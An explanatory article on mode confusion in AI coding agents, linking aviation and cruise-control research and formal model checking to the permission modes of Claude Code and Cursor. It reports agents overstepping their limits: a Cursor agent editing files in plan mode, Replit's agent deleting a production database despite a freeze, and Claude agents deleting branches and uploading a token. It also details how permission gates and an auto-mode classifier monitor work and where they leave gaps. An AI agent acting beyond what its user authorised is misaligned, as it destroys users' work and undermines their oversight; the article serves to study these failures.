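# Mode Confusion in AI Agents: Mistaken Beliefs About What an Agent Is Currently Permitted to Do

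## What a mode is and how a person can be wrong about it

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about the current state of a machine. A person may be wrong about which state is active, or may know which state is active but be wrong about what it does. Researchers have studied the problem among airline pilots since flight computers took over much of the flying, and among drivers since cars began to steer themselves. It now also affects people who use AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by editing files, running commands or working in other software. Many agent products offer several permission modes, settings that decide which actions the agent may take without asking the user first.

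The forum thread *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing; user meant "update plan" not "execute"* describes a case in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A user was running version 2.6.11, from March 2026, in plan mode, a permission mode in which the agent researches and proposes changes without making them. While discussing one of the section headings in an existing plan, the user typed "let's use it", meaning that the heading should go into the plan. The agent carried out the whole plan and changed files. The user wrote, "I was surprised that edits were possible at all in Plan mode." Cursor's staff answered that a session should not leave plan mode automatically unless the user's settings allow it, and the user replied that the switch had been automatic. The staff could not reproduce the fault but later announced an update that addressed it.

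### Modes, mode errors and surprises

A mode is a state of a system that changes what an input does or what the system will do on its own. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) uses a universal remote control as an everyday example. Someone presses "VCR" and starts a film. When the phone rings, they press "mute", but the sound continues because the remote is still in VCR mode and "mute" is a television command. The remote has no light or display to show its mode, so they can only know the mode by remembering which mode button they pressed last.

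Pressing "mute" there is a mode error, an action that would suit one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA on pilots and cockpit automation, called mode error a breakdown of person and machine together. It requires both a person who loses track of the mode and a machine built so that the same action means different things at different times.

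Mode awareness is knowing which mode is active, what it does and what the system will do next. Knowing what comes next hardly matters for a remote control, which stays in a mode until someone presses a button, but it matters a great deal for an autopilot, which can change modes without a direct command from the pilot. The Cursor session shows that it matters for agents too.

An automation surprise is the moment when a system does something, or fails to do something, that its user did not expect. Andre and Degani complained in 1997 that people used the phrase loosely. Confusion is a state of belief and surprise is an event, and the two can occur far apart in time. Degani gave an example from his own driving. On a rainy night he set his car's cruise control at 40 miles per hour, and when the traffic sped up he pressed the accelerator and drove on at 60. About ten miles later he had forgotten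 that the cruise control was engaged, and nothing in the car indicated it. He lifted his foot on an exit ramp, expecting to slow down for the turn. Just below 40 the cruise control took over again and the car sped into the intersection, which was empty.

His belief could have been false for most of those ten miles without any consequence. If he had taken a different exit, a survey of surprises would have missed him. A person can also know exactly which mode is active and what it permits, and still be surprised by what the machine does within those limits.

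Sarter and Woods also saw that autonomy changes the kind of mode error a person can make. Early research dealt with devices such as word processors, which only reacted to the user, so a false belief about the mode had no effect until the user pressed something. A flight computer can run long sequences without further input, so a pilot who is wrong about its mode can do harm by failing to intervene. Sarter and Woods class this as an error of omission, and a person using an AI agent can make the same error.

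### Agents and partly automated cars

An agent acts through tool calls, each a single action outside the conversation, such as editing a file or running a command. An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one such action before it runs. The permission mode determines which tool calls need a prompt. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, as of 24 November 2026, describes a Manual mode that stops for the user before most edits, shell commands and network access, and an auto mode in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

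A background run is agent work that continues while the user is not watching the session. A handoff occurs when work passes between user and agent, between agents, or from one session to the next. For example, one session may write a plan to a file for another to pick up.

Like the mute button, Shift+Tab in Claude Code does different things at different times. During planning, it takes the session out of plan mode. If the agent has just presented its plan and the approval prompt is open, it approves the plan, and editing begins. Anthropic warns users to press Escape first. But most of what users enter into an agent is ordinary language, which makes mode errors harder to pin down than they are with keys. "Let's use it" has no fixed meaning in any mode. Its effect in the Cursor session depended both on what the software permitted and on how the model interpreted the phrase.

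The nearest counterpart on the road is partial automation (SAE Level 2), in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must supervise. Either the driver or the system can switch the automation off, which is called disengagement. A driver who doesn't notice a disengagement may keep supervising a system that has stopped steering.

### Display, enforcement, belief and intention

Discussions of agent mishaps tend to conflate four things. The display is what the product shows, such as a status bar that reads "plan mode on". Enforcement is which actions the software would allow if the agent attempted them. Belief is what the user would say if asked what the agent can do right now. Intention is what the user meant to authorise. Any two of these can differ, but only a mismatch between belief and enforcement is mode confusion.

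In the Cursor session, the user believed that no edit could happen before an explicit go-ahead, but the software allowed edits after a vague remark. That mismatch is mode confusion, even though the software was also faulty. The agent separately misread the user's intention, which was to add a heading. It would have done so even if the user had known that plan mode could allow edits without an explicit go-ahead.

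Enforcement is the hardest of the four to see from outside. Pocock's *Agent mode*, a glossary entry for developers, describes an agent's mode as a gate that allows or blocks each tool call, combined with instructions that steer the model away from trying the blocked ones. A user who sees no edits cannot tell whether the gate blocked them or the instructions kept the agent from trying.

Even experts can be wrong about what a mode does. Ronacher (2025) had assumed that Claude Code's plan mode made the agent's tools read-only. When he examined the program's implementation in December 2025 for *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, he found a short set of instructions, with repeated reminders, telling the model not to edit. The file-editing tool was still there, and he could find no other enforcement. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, however, edits are blocked until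 the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. Both accounts may be right, because eleven months of releases separate them and Ronacher habitually ran the agent with all permissions granted, which is close to the exception Anthropic describes.

Someone who believes, as Ronacher did at first, that the agent can't edit could go months without a hint that this is false. The agent is able to edit the whole time, but it won't as long as the model follows its instructions. The mistake only becomes visible when the model lapses, and models do lapse. In the thread *Plan mode triggers code changes*, Cursor's staff acknowledged that Plan mode did not reliably keep to its read-only limits, especially in long conversations, and they had no date yet for a fix.

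When an agent breaks a rule, though, the agent itself is at fault, and the user may not have been confused. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes the case of Replit's coding agent, which deleted a company founder's production database in July 2025 despite an explicit freeze. Such a deletion does not show whether the user was confused. A user who believes that a freeze technically blocks changes is wrong about how it is enforced, but one who knows that it is only an instruction, and trusts the model to follow it, has correct beliefs and has taken a bad risk.

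Agents can also do too little. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), one user describes explicitly allowing an agent to make edits and getting more proposals instead. This is not mode confusion either, because the user was right about what the agent was permitted to do.

A display's label can be wrong, or it can be missing, as on the remote control. In Degani's car, every part worked as designed, but the cruise-control switches sat in the same position whether the system was dormant or about to take over. Andre and Degani point out that a driver who understood the system perfectly but didn't remember the last few miles could not have told the two states apart. A bad display can cause a false belief but is different from one, since a driver who remembered those miles would have been fine, and many people fail to read a display that is correct.

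The gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what its user intends causes at least as much trouble as mode confusion, and is the problem most easily mistaken for it. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published examples from its internal log of agent misbehaviour, citing its model Claude Opus 4.6 for the same pattern. In one case an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and in another it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributed these to the model taking initiative the user had not intended. Nothing in the examples suggests that the engineers were wrong about what the agent was able to do. They may have known exactly what it could do but not expected it to take these actions.

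Existing categories do not always separate a user's beliefs about permissions from their intentions for the task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* defines a "boundary violation" by what the user understood they had delegated, which could refer to either. A count of boundary violations would therefore be a poor measure of how common mode confusion is. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the distinction more clearly in *Let the Agent Do It?*. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, they recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. One interviewee had approved an action with one expectation and watched the agent do something else. The interviewee knew the permission existed, but it covered more than they had in mind.

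### Three false beliefs and their directions

Mode confusion comes in three forms. A person can be wrong about which mode is active (mistaken mode), what the active mode allows (mistaken scope), or whether the agent is working, waiting or finished (mistaken activity).

A mistaken mode and a mistaken scope tend to have different causes. Sarter and Woods traced pilots' problems to faulty mental models of the automation and to opaque indications of what it was doing. People often mistake the mode because they lose track of it, and a clearer status display can help. A mistaken scope comes from not knowing what the mode permits. For example, Claude Code's status bar can clearly display "accept edits on" without showing that this mode also lets the agent delete and move files in the working directory without a prompt.

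A user's belief about the mode can also become outdated when the default changes. In 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that sessions on several of its plans would start in auto mode. Earlier versions started in Manual. The first time a user's terminal session starts in auto mode because of this change, the program shows a one-time notice at the top. Someone who scrolls past it may still believe that sessions start in Manual.

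Mistaken activity, in which a user is wrong about what the agent is doing now, has less to do with permission than with timing. A user who thinks the agent is waiting for an answer when it is still working sees no reason to stop it. The user may also have no good way to check. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that one cannot really perceive what sub-agents (helper agents started by a main agent) are doing.

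Each false belief can underestimate or overestimate what the agent is free to do. A user who underestimates it may get changes nobody expected, while one who overestimates it may find that work was not done. Overestimation gets less attention because it rarely destroys anything, but aviation researchers know it well. Some of the pilots Sarter and Woods tested typed a new target into the flight computer without activating a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Victor Riley, a human-factors consultant, wrote in Aviation Today in 2005 that one of the most common mode errors is assuming that automation will perform a task when the current mode does not enable it.

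The table gives one example of each. One comes from a Cursor user's report, and the rest follow from Claude Code's documented behaviour as of 24 November 2026. The last row concerns what the agent is doing rather than what it is permitted to do.

| False belief | User thinks the agent may do less than it may | User thinks the agent may do more than it may |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken mode | The user expects Manual mode, as in older versions, but the session has started in auto mode (v2.1.283 or later). | The user has written "auto" into a project's settings file, where it has no effect, and the session starts in Manual mode with no error. |
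| Mistaken scope | In accept-edits mode the user expects a prompt before any deletion, but the agent can delete files in the working directory without one. | The user starts an unattended run without setting a mode and expects every command to go through, but the software denies calls that need approval (v2.1.302 or later). |
| Mistaken activity | The user leaves the desk believing that the agent is waiting for a decision on its plan, but it is creating files (Cursor 2.1.36). | The user leaves a Manual-mode session to get on with the job, but it has stopped at an approval prompt. |

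A real session does not always fit in one cell of the table. The Cursor user who posted *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* was running a version from November 2025 and came back to about 50 unwanted files. The user was wrong about the activity, since the agent was working, and about the mode, since the session had left plan mode. The user was arguably also wrong about the scope, in believing that nothing could start without a confirmation. The cause is uncertain because the user had the agent write most of the incident report, and its diagnosis is a guess, though Cursor's staff confirmed that they already knew of plans executing without confirmation. The user asked the agent "how did we get from plan mode into agent mode?", a question close to the title of Sarter and Woods's 1993 paper on pilots, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

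## How analysts find mode problems in a design

When a user asks how a system got into its current mode, the answer is usually in the design, and an analyst can often find it by studying the design before anyone has used the product. The methods for doing this came from a change in how researchers understood mode errors.

### From text editors to autopilots

Some text editors of around 1980 had one mode for typing text and another for giving commands. Someone who started typing a sentence in command mode sent the editor a string of commands instead. In 1981 the psychologist Donald Norman classified such mistakes as slips of action, in which a person means to do the right thing but does something else. He later wrote that the way to cause them is to "change the rules" from one mode to the next.

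Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, found "slip" an awkward label for a mode error, because the person does exactly what they meant to do. They misunderstand the situation because they have lost track of the mode, which determines what the action does, so carrying out the action more carefully would not help.

A text editor shows the result of a mistaken keystroke at once, and mistakes with early automation were almost as easy to notice. Sarter and Woods describe early systems as having few modes, one overall setting for each function, a fixed place on the display to show it, and feedback quick enough for operators to catch their errors. In papers published between 1992 and 1995, they argued that newer cockpits had lost these features. Pilots now had to track modes that could change without anyone touching the controls.

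Part of the difficulty was the number of modes. A flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route, gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. They had to know how each one worked, when to choose it and how to switch smoothly between them. The automation also made indirect mode changes, which the pilot did not directly command. It might switch modes when the aircraft reached a preset altitude, or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration.

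Modes also interacted, so the same button could activate different modes depending on what the system was doing when the pilot pressed it. Feedback was weak because mode indications were spread across several displays, and a wrong setting might have no visible effect for a long time. In one cockpit, a vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute and a flight path angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost the same on the display.

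An airliner's approach to Bangalore in 1990 involved most of these problems. The pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered earlier, the selection also put the automation into "open descent", a mode that idles the engines and ignores programmed altitude limits. There were at least two other ways to enter that mode, both of which required pulling a knob. In Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the pilot did not know that the aircraft was inside the 200-foot band, so he expected no mode change and had no particular reason to check for one. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened.

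*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) later reduced the causes to three conditions that are most dangerous in combination: the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the user doesn't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The paper also found that crews generally discovered the mismatch when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where its descent should have begun, rather than from their displays.

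A designer can use a list of causes to decide where to look, but the list can't show whether a particular design will mislead anyone, since a system can have dozens of modes and several indirect changes that match what its users expect. Woods and colleagues recommended drawing a diagram of every state the system can be in and every event that moves it from one state to another, then using the diagram to decide what to test with real operators. Asaf Degani and his collaborators developed such diagrams into a method.

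### Degani's cruise control, state by state

Degani's framework, called Ofan after a Hebrew word for a set of wheels, represents a person using a machine as five parts that run at the same time: the environment, the user's task, the controls, the displays and the machine. Each part is a finite state machine, which means it has a list of states and rules for which event moves it from one state to the next. A change in one part can trigger a change in another.

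Andre and Degani applied the framework to the cruise control that sped Degani's car into an intersection. They divided speed control into five levels, each combining a machine state with a driver state.

| Level | Cruise control | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls speed |
| 2 | On | Controls speed |
| 3 | On, speed stored | Controls speed |
| 4 | On, speed stored, engaged | Overrides it with the accelerator |
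| 5 | On, speed stored, engaged, active | Idle |

Degani's drive started at level 1. Switching the system on took it to level 2, and pressing "set speed" at 40 miles per hour took it straight to level 5. When he pressed the accelerator, it moved to level 4. He then lifted his foot, and the system stayed at level 4 until the car slowed to 40, when it returned to level 5. If he had touched the brake instead, it would have dropped to level 3 and remained dormant until he pressed "resume". The return to level 5 from level 4 is the only automatic transition in the design, and the driver triggers all the others by pressing or sliding something.

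To predict what a machine will do next, a person needs an accurate model of its states and transitions, needs to sense the events that trigger them, and needs to know which state it is in now. Andre and Degani added a strict condition, which is that the person must be able to get the current state from the interface, without remembering anything. Under that condition the cruise control fails. Write $d(s)$ for what the interface shows in state $s$, and $\delta(s,e)$ for the state that follows when event $e$ happens in state $s$. Let $e$ be the car slowing to 40 with the driver's foot off the accelerator. Then

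$$d(2)=d(4), \quad\text{but}\quad \delta(2,e)=2 \ \text{ and } \ \delta(4,e)=5.$$

In words, levels 2 and 4 look identical to the driver, but the same event leaves the car slowing down in one and under automatic control in the other. An indicator that lit up whenever the system was engaged would make $d(2)$ and $d(4)$ different and remove the fault, at least in theory.

Real drivers have memories, and Degani would presumably have passed his own test a minute after setting the speed. The no-memory condition therefore flags many designs that people use without difficulty most of the time, including most television remotes. It is still a defensible standard for designers, because trouble comes when memory fails.

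### Comparing the machine with the user's idea of it

The cruise-control analysis assumes that the driver understands the system completely, but many users don't. Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann therefore added a second state machine, which represents how the user thinks the system behaves. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004), which surveys and extends this work, describes how Degani and Heymann write the two machines separately, combine them, and search the combination for states that signal a problem.

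The idea can be put in a few symbols. Let $s$ be the state of the real machine and $u$ the mode that the user's model has reached. The user's model is normally coarser, since nobody needs to know every internal state, so the analyst also supplies a mapping $\pi$ that gives, for each real state, the mode the user ought to think is active. Both machines start in agreement and then receive the same events. An event that has no place in the user's model leaves $u$ where it was. The design fits the user's model if

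$$\pi(s)=u \quad \text{for every reachable pair } (s,u),$$

and it permits a mode confusion if there is some reachable pair with $\pi(s)\neq u$. In other words, the analyst is looking for a sequence of events, starting from a point where the user is right, that ends with the machine in one mode and the user's model in another. The word "reachable" matters because anyone can write down a mismatched pair. It counts only if something the user and the machine can do leads there.

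Degani and Heymann distinguish three kinds of mismatch between a machine and the user's model of it. In an "error" state, the user's model has the wrong mode. In a "blocking" state, the user can trigger a change that their model leaves out. In an "augmenting" state, the model includes a change that the machine will not make.

A small example from Bredereke and Lankenau shows why comparing states works better than waiting for unexpected behavior. A machine has four modes, but its user knows of only three. If the user enters *a* four times, the machine outputs *x, y, z, x*, as expected. If the user enters *a, b, a, a*, they expect the same outputs, but the machine produces *x, y, z, z*. The user's model goes wrong at the second input, but the output doesn't reveal the error until the fourth, so a tester who stopped after three inputs would miss it.

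Eom and Lee (2015), in *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, applied the same reasoning to a system that also maintains a distance from the car in front. The system they studied has six internal states, but a common dashboard design shows the driver only three modes: off, standby and active. "Standby" covers both a system that the driver has just switched on and one that the driver engaged and then cancelled. The driver must press a different button in each case to start speed control, and drivers often confuse the two.

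Under Eom and Lee's rule, two states may share a displayed mode only if the driver can take the same actions in both and each action leads to states that may also share a mode. When two states break this rule, the designer can split the mode on the display or change the machine to remove the difference. Splitting the mode gives the driver one more mode to learn. In Eom and Lee's simulator trials, changing the machine produced the more compact and acceptable interface.

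### Searching every state by computer

A person can check six states by hand, but a cockpit has too many. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) proposed using model checking, in which a program explores every state that a described system can reach and reports any that break a stated rule. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) works through a case from a NASA study of 22 airline crews in flight simulators.

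An MD-88 was climbing to 5,000 feet. Its autopilot has a "pitch mode", which determines how the aircraft climbs, and a separate "capture" setting, which makes it stop at the selected altitude. The captain had armed capture. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to another pitch mode, altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. This switch disarmed the capture setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which returned the autopilot to vertical-speed mode. Because capture was now disarmed, the autopilot would not stop the climb at 5,000 feet. Passing that altitude at about 4,000 feet per minute, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

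Rushby described the autopilot with just two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture was armed. He left out speeds and climb rates, since only the changes between modes mattered. For the pilot he assumed a simple and plausible belief: once capture is armed, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. He then wrote down what it would mean for the pilot to be right. With $i$ for "the pilot's model has capture on", $a$ for "capture is armed" and $p$ for the pitch mode, the rule is

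$$i \iff (a \ \text{ or } \ p=\text{altitude capture}).$$

The rule is that the pilot should expect the aircraft to level off if and only if it will. This is the comparison $\pi(s)=u$ again, with only two modes for the user. Rushby gave the description to Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a state-exploration program from Stanford University. In 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, it found a three-event sequence that broke the rule.

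| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot's model: capture on? | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and NASA's Everett Palmer had already found this flaw by reading through a formal description of the autopilot to look for indirect mode changes. They suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft had levelled off. When Rushby made that change in his own model, the program found a different problem, which was that selecting altitude hold now disarmed capture while the pilot's model still had it armed. He fixed that, and the program found a third problem. A pilot who pressed the capture button again late in the climb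 would expect to cancel the level-off, but the aircraft would still level off. After he made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, the search covered all seven reachable states and found no further problems.

Leveson and Palmer's repair also had the second problem. They had not reported it from their reading, though they had warned that their fix might have side effects. This is the best argument for automating the search, because a repair is a new design and few people will re-read the whole specification after every change. Test pilots are similarly limited because they can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

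Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot. He added an event called "whoops", which could occur at any time and flip the pilot's belief about whether capture was armed. Errors appeared everywhere. He then gave the cockpit a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot reset their belief from the light before every action. The errors disappeared when he required the belief to be right only after the pilot's own actions. This result depends on the pilot looking at the light every time, but Woods and Sarter had found that crews seldom discover their mistakes from displays.

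### What a search can and cannot establish

A sequence like the one in the table proves that this design, used by someone with this belief, can lead to a state in which the belief is false. A search that finds no such sequence proves less. In *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Shaikh and Krishnan (2013) used a program that looks only a limited number of steps ahead, and they warn that "safe" means safe within that limit. Rushby's search had no such limit, but it covered only his description of the autopilot, and he wrote that he had no idea whether the description matched the real autopilot.

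Simplification can also produce false alarms. Rushby deliberately left physically impossible sequences in his model, such as reaching an altitude and then approaching it. If a model that allows too many sequences contains no mismatch of this kind, a stricter one won't either, so the analyst only has to check whether the sequences that show a mismatch could really happen.

An analyst's assumptions about the user are less reliable than the model of the machine. A pilot who knew that changing the pitch mode during the level-off cancels the level-off would not have been confused. If Rushby had assumed that the pilot knew this, the first search would have found no problem with the same autopilot at that step. Analysts cannot look up what pilots actually believe, and Bredereke and Lankenau call extracting one person's mental model notoriously difficult, partly because people learn and forget, and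 partly because they use a simplified version of what they know while working.

Rushby argues that most of the surprises in the literature come from automation so badly designed that no plausible model could represent it accurately, and hardly any from pilots with peculiar ideas. That may be true in general, but it is too strong for his own example, where one extra rule would have corrected the pilot's misunderstanding.

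A more convincing way around the problem is to use a user model that is already written down, such as the instruction manual, as Rushby suggests. If the search finds a mismatch between the manual and the system, anyone who believes the manual will be wrong at that point. Rushby also suggests checking the mental model of one aircraft against the automation of another to find where pilots who switch from the first to the second will go wrong. Similarly, the behaviour of a product's older version could be used as the model for users who have just received an update.

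Analysts also disagree about what counts as a mismatch. Bredereke and Lankenau object that other computer-based methods require the user's model and the machine to be equivalent. A caller doesn't know whether they will hear a ringing tone or a busy tone after dialing, and neither would surprise them. Bredereke and Lankenau therefore count a mode confusion only when the machine, as the user perceives it, does something the user's expectations rule out or fails to do something they require, and only when the difference affects safety. This definition is better for studying false beliefs because it excludes users who know they are unsure which mode is active. Uncertainty can still cause trouble, since keeping several possibilities in mind is hard, but it is a separate problem that needs a different remedy.

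A formal model records only whether two states look different, so it can miss a display that people overlook. The MD-88 had a small window that read "ALT" while capture was armed and went blank when it was not, so by Degani's test a pilot could tell the two conditions apart. The captain still climbed most of another thousand feet before noticing. Eom and Lee conclude that formal methods cannot detect a vague or inappropriate display, which takes an experiment with people. The search also cannot identify the cause of a false belief. The captain may not have known that the autopilot would disarm capture, or may have known and missed the blank window, and the sequence of events is the same in both cases.

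These methods don't measure how often a mode problem will confuse people. Murφ reported three flaws in successive versions of the autopilot, but its output doesn't show which of them would trouble pilots most often, or whether any of them ever would. To find out how many people hold a false belief, researchers have to observe people, as NASA did with its 22 crews and Sarter and Woods did in their own simulator experiment.

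The method also requires that an analyst be able to write down the system's mode changes as rules. This is already difficult when a change depends on continuous quantities such as airspeed. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* examines an incident involving an Airbus's automatic speed protection and shows that model checking alone has trouble with such a system and works better alongside simulation. An AI agent that judges from a vague remark whether to start editing follows no fixed rule, although the software gate that allows or blocks its tool calls usually does.

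## The permission states of current agent products

The software gate in Claude Code follows rules that Anthropic publishes, so an analyst can compare the gate with a user's mental model of it, much as Rushby did with the autopilot. The product's modes include Manual, accept-edits, plan, auto and bypass. In auto mode, a model that Anthropic calls the classifier reviews actions. Bypass mode removes almost all checks, and a session can enter it only if the user made it available at launch.

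The table gives the main transitions for a terminal session, according to Anthropic's documentation as of 24 November 2026, which covers releases up to v2.1.311.

| State | Input or event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shift+Tab | Accept edits |
| Accept edits | Shift+Tab | Plan |
| Manual or accept edits | User answers a shell-command prompt with "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | Auto |
| Plan, no approval prompt open | Shift+Tab | Bypass if available, otherwise auto if available, otherwise Manual |
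| Plan, approval prompt open | Shift+Tab | Plan approved, editing begins |
| Plan, approval prompt open | "Yes, and use auto mode" | Auto |
| Plan, approval prompt open | "Yes, manually approve edits" | Manual |
| Plan, approval prompt open | "No, keep planning" | Plan |
| Bypass | Shift+Tab | Auto if available, otherwise Manual |
| Auto | Shift+Tab | Manual |
| Auto | Classifier blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in total | Auto paused, prompts return |
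| Auto paused | User approves the action in the prompt | Auto |

Approving a plan also changes the permission mode. A user who answers "Yes, and use auto mode" accepts the plan and gives up routine permission prompts for the work that follows. To plan again, the user has to switch back to plan mode.

The wording of that answer depends on the session. If auto mode is unavailable, it reads "Yes, auto-accept edits". If the user started the session with bypass enabled, it is an option to switch to bypass, with no further prompts. Someone who picks the same line by habit can therefore end up in three different modes in three sessions.

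### Shift+Tab during planning

Rushby suggested using the instruction manual as the user's mental model, and Claude Code's manual is a good test of this idea. The 23 September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described pressing Shift+Tab again as a way to leave plan mode without approving a plan. The November version limits this to times when no approval prompt is open, so someone who learned the key in September may not know about the limit.

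| Event | Claude Code | User's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts in Manual | Manual | Manual | Yes |
| User presses Shift+Tab twice | Plan | Plan | Yes |
| Agent presents its plan | Plan, approval prompt open | Plan | Yes |
| User presses Shift+Tab | Plan approved, editing begins | Plan mode left, nothing approved | No |

Anthropic may have changed the software between the two dates or only corrected the instructions, but the user's mistake is the same either way.

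The status bar might not show this mistake. Anthropic doesn't specify which approving answer the keystroke selects. If it selects auto mode, in a session where auto is available and bypass isn't, then leaving the planning stage and approving the plan both lead to auto, and the bar reads "auto mode on" either way. The user would be right about the mode but wrong about what the agent is doing, which is a mistaken activity.

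### Plan mode when bypass is available

When bypass mode is available in an interactive terminal session, even if it isn't active, plan mode no longer blocks edits, and the agent is only instructed not to make them. The startup flag `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, for example, adds bypass mode to the Shift+Tab cycle without turning it on, so a user who includes the flag for later convenience weakens plan mode from the start of the session.

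Degani's test of the display catches the problem. Let $s_1$ be plan mode in an ordinary session and $s_2$ plan mode with bypass available. Let $e$ be an attempt by the agent to edit a file, and write $o(s,e)$ for the outcome. Then

$$d(s_1)=d(s_2)=\text{"plan mode on"}, \quad\text{but}\quad o(s_1,e)=\text{blocked} \ \text{ and } \ o(s_2,e)=\text{file changed}.$$

A user who started the session with bypass enabled gets a clue only after the planning is over, when the approval prompt offers to switch to bypass.

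The exception has also narrowed since September, when it covered every session with bypass available. By late November, plan mode kept its blocks in the chat panel of VS Code (a code editor) and in runs without an interactive terminal. A user who learned the exception in September could therefore be wrong about it two months later.

An ordinary planning session can also do more than read. When auto mode is available, the classifier by default reviews the agent's shell commands, and the ones it approves run without a prompt. Otherwise the user gets a prompt for any command outside a built-in read-only set. In v2.1.212 through v2.1.217, sessions without bypass prompted for every command outside that set, even when auto mode was available. Anyone who learned plan mode on one of those releases would expect prompts that later releases don't show.

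### Labels that mislead about scope

Accept-edits mode lets the agent run seven shell commands in the working directory without a prompt: `mkdir`, `touch`, `rm`, `rmdir`, `mv`, `cp` and `sed`. Two of these, `rm` and `rmdir`, delete files or directories. The summary table in Anthropic's September documentation listed four of the seven commands followed by "etc.", and neither deletion command was among the four. The full list appeared much further down. Some deletions still trigger a prompt, such as an attempt to remove the working directory itself.

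Other labels suggest too much freedom. When Claude Code's status bar shows "don't ask on", the agent refuses nearly every call that would otherwise have prompted the user. A user could easily read the label as permission for the agent to do anything without asking. Anthropic intends this mode for automated pipelines.

In the settings file, the value `default` can also mislead users because it means Manual mode, although interactive sessions have started in auto mode by default since v2.1.283. As of September, Anthropic's cloud sessions displayed the same value as "Accept edits", because those sessions approve file edits in advance in every mode.

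The most serious mismatch in the September documentation affects people who supervise a terminal session from a phone or browser. A dropdown there shows the session's mode and normally updates when someone changes the mode at the terminal. But the session never reports bypass, so if a user switches from Manual to bypass at the terminal, the dropdown still shows Manual. Before v2.1.202, some of these sessions didn't report their mode at all.

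Auto mode can block a command that one of the user's own rules allowed to run without a prompt in Manual mode. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad rules that the user has written, such as one that allows every Python command, and restores them afterwards. Users may not expect this if they assume that each successive mode allows everything the previous one does and more.

### Mode changes that the user did not command

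Anthropic changed the starting mode to auto in stages, beginning on 14 August 2026 with new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In September, sessions for Enterprise customers and users of several cloud providers still started in Manual. From v2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto on every plan, and in late October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. If the user's mental model is based on the older version, a search for mismatches between that model and the current product finds one after a single event, the start of a session.

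In September, the first session after an upgrade to a version with the new default still started in Manual, and auto took effect only in later sessions. A careful user who checked the status bar right after updating would have concluded that nothing had changed.

Some users still get Manual mode when they expect auto mode. Claude Code falls back to Manual when auto mode is unavailable, for example because Anthropic has temporarily turned it off on its servers or the chosen model doesn't support it. An administrator can also disable auto mode during a session, and Claude Code then shows a message.

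Prompts return when either of two counts reaches its limit. In the September documentation, any allowed action reset the count of consecutive blocks, while the total count accumulated over the whole session. So one user may get prompts after three blocks in a row, and another only after a twentieth block hours into the session. Users can't change either limit.

When the user approves the prompted action, auto mode also resumes, and the classifier goes back to reviewing later actions. The user could easily take the prompt as a sign that the session was back in Manual and expect another prompt before the next command, but there may not be one. Anthropic lists six status-bar labels, and none of them is for a paused auto mode. Similarly, in Degani's cruise control example, the driver took over for a while, and then an ordinary action gave control back to the machine.

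A run with no person to ask can't return to prompts, and Anthropic has given different accounts of what happens instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an undated engineering post, describes a run that ends when it reaches either limit. By September 2026, the agent kept working after reaching a limit, although the blocked action didn't run. A user who relied on the post might believe that a run had stopped when it was still going.

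Prompts can also expire. Since v2.1.281, if an agent in auto or bypass mode tries to delete something critical, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code opens a terminal prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code blocks the command and the agent continues working. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code stops showing them and blocks such commands immediately, until the user sends a new message.

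### Limits stated in conversation

A user in auto mode might type "don't push", meaning that the agent must not upload its changes to the shared repository. The classifier rereads the user's messages at each check, so it sees the instruction and blocks the push, even though its default rules would allow one. Anthropic specifies that only a later message from the user can lift the limit, and that the agent can't lift it by deciding for itself that some condition has been met.

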